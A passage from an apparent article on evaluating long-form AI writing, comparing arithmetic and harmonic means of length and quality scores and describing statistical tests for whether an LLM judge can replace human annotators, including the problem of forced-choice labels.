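| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 85.3 | 45 | 10.5 |
| Invented: equally short, much worse writing | 5.6 | 50 | 28 | 10.1 |
| Invented: mediocre on both | 40 | 42 | 41 | 41 |
| GPT-4o, planned and written in sections | 86.8 | 87.5 | 87 | 87 |

The mean ranks GPT-4o above the model that is mediocre on both length and quality, even though GPT-4o fails almost completely on length. The harmonic mean reverses that order, but it barely reflects the quality of short texts. If GPT-4o's quality score fell from 85.3 to 50, its harmonic mean would drop by less than half a point. The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to errors in the lower score. If a different way of counting words raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 10, its mean would rise by about 2 points and its harmonic mean by more than 7.

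With the harmonic mean, the result also depends on the order of calculation. Suppose one text scores 100 for length and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 100. Averaging each measure across the texts first gives 50 and 50, so the harmonic mean is 50. Taking each text's harmonic mean first gives 0 and 0, so the average is 0. Over all 120 LongBench-Write requests, GPT-4o's average scores of 65.3 for length and 91.8 for quality have a harmonic mean of 76. Calculating the harmonic mean for each of the four length groups and then averaging, weighted by group size, gives 70. The ordinary mean is 79 either way.

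The harmonic mean is the better choice for someone who needs a complete 10,000-word report, since an excellent opening alone is of little use to them. For someone who wants material to edit, the arithmetic mean may better reflect the text's value. No single number can replace the two separate scores, which take little extra space in a table.

### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

Because experts disagree with each other, a judge's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it could replace one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

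1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the left-out annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

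The margin reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, so the test is most lenient when the judge would replace an expert. If an expert matches or beats the judge on 85% of items and the judge matches or beats the expert on 70%, the judge can still succeed, given enough items.

At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, but results varied within datasets. On SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency, so a judge that passes for one quality can't automatically be trusted with another.

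The test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is difficult with long texts because each person can read only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of them with the judge's label. The judge passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement between humans is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44.

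With step-by-step prompting, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) passed the test. Choosing the best prompting method for each judge raised this to 95 (47%). The test could be checked directly on one image dataset because its correct labels were known. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human on that dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

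Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. For reports of 10,000 words, that still means 300 readings, which would take about 200 hours at 250 words a minute, not including the time to record verdicts.

A raw ranking can still be wrong even if the judge passes either test. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can then rely on the judge's labels with confidence, while Arawjo argues that a correction is always necessary. Arawjo's position is more convincing for rankings, because the tests pool texts from different models and allow a margin that may be larger than the gap between two of those models. A judge could match a typical annotator overall and still favour one model's style.

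### When several answers are reasonable

Low agreement between humans can make these tests meaningless. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge answering at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority while ignoring a smaller group with its own consistent view.

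Sometimes an annotator would accept more than one answer. A report that calls a flood barrier "long-awaited" could reasonably pass or fail a neutrality check, but most annotation forms require a yes or a no. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this format forced choice and contrast it with asking people to select every answer they consider reasonable.

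Forcing experts to pass or fail every report can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge model. Suppose 60 of 100 reports have a clear answer and 40 could go either way, and the experts pass 30 of those 40. Judge A gets all 60 clear cases right and fails every unclear one, so it matches the experts on 70 reports. Judge B gets only 50 clear cases right but passes every unclear one, so it matches them on 80. Judge B looks better, although it got ten clear cases wrong and judge A got none wrong.

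Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen when they allowed for several reasonable answers. They suggest deciding in advance how many raters must find an answer reasonable before it counts, since this is a policy choice that the data can't determine.

The same problem affects the statistical corrections, which treat the human label as the truth. If 45 of the 60 clear reports pass, the pass rate is 45% when only clear passes count and 85% when every defensible pass counts. Prediction-powered inference would estimate 75%, the rate at which these experts happened to say yes, and its error range would not include the uncertainty about what the criterion means. Adding "either answer is reasonable" to the form would identify the 40 unclear reports, making it possible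 to publish both rates.
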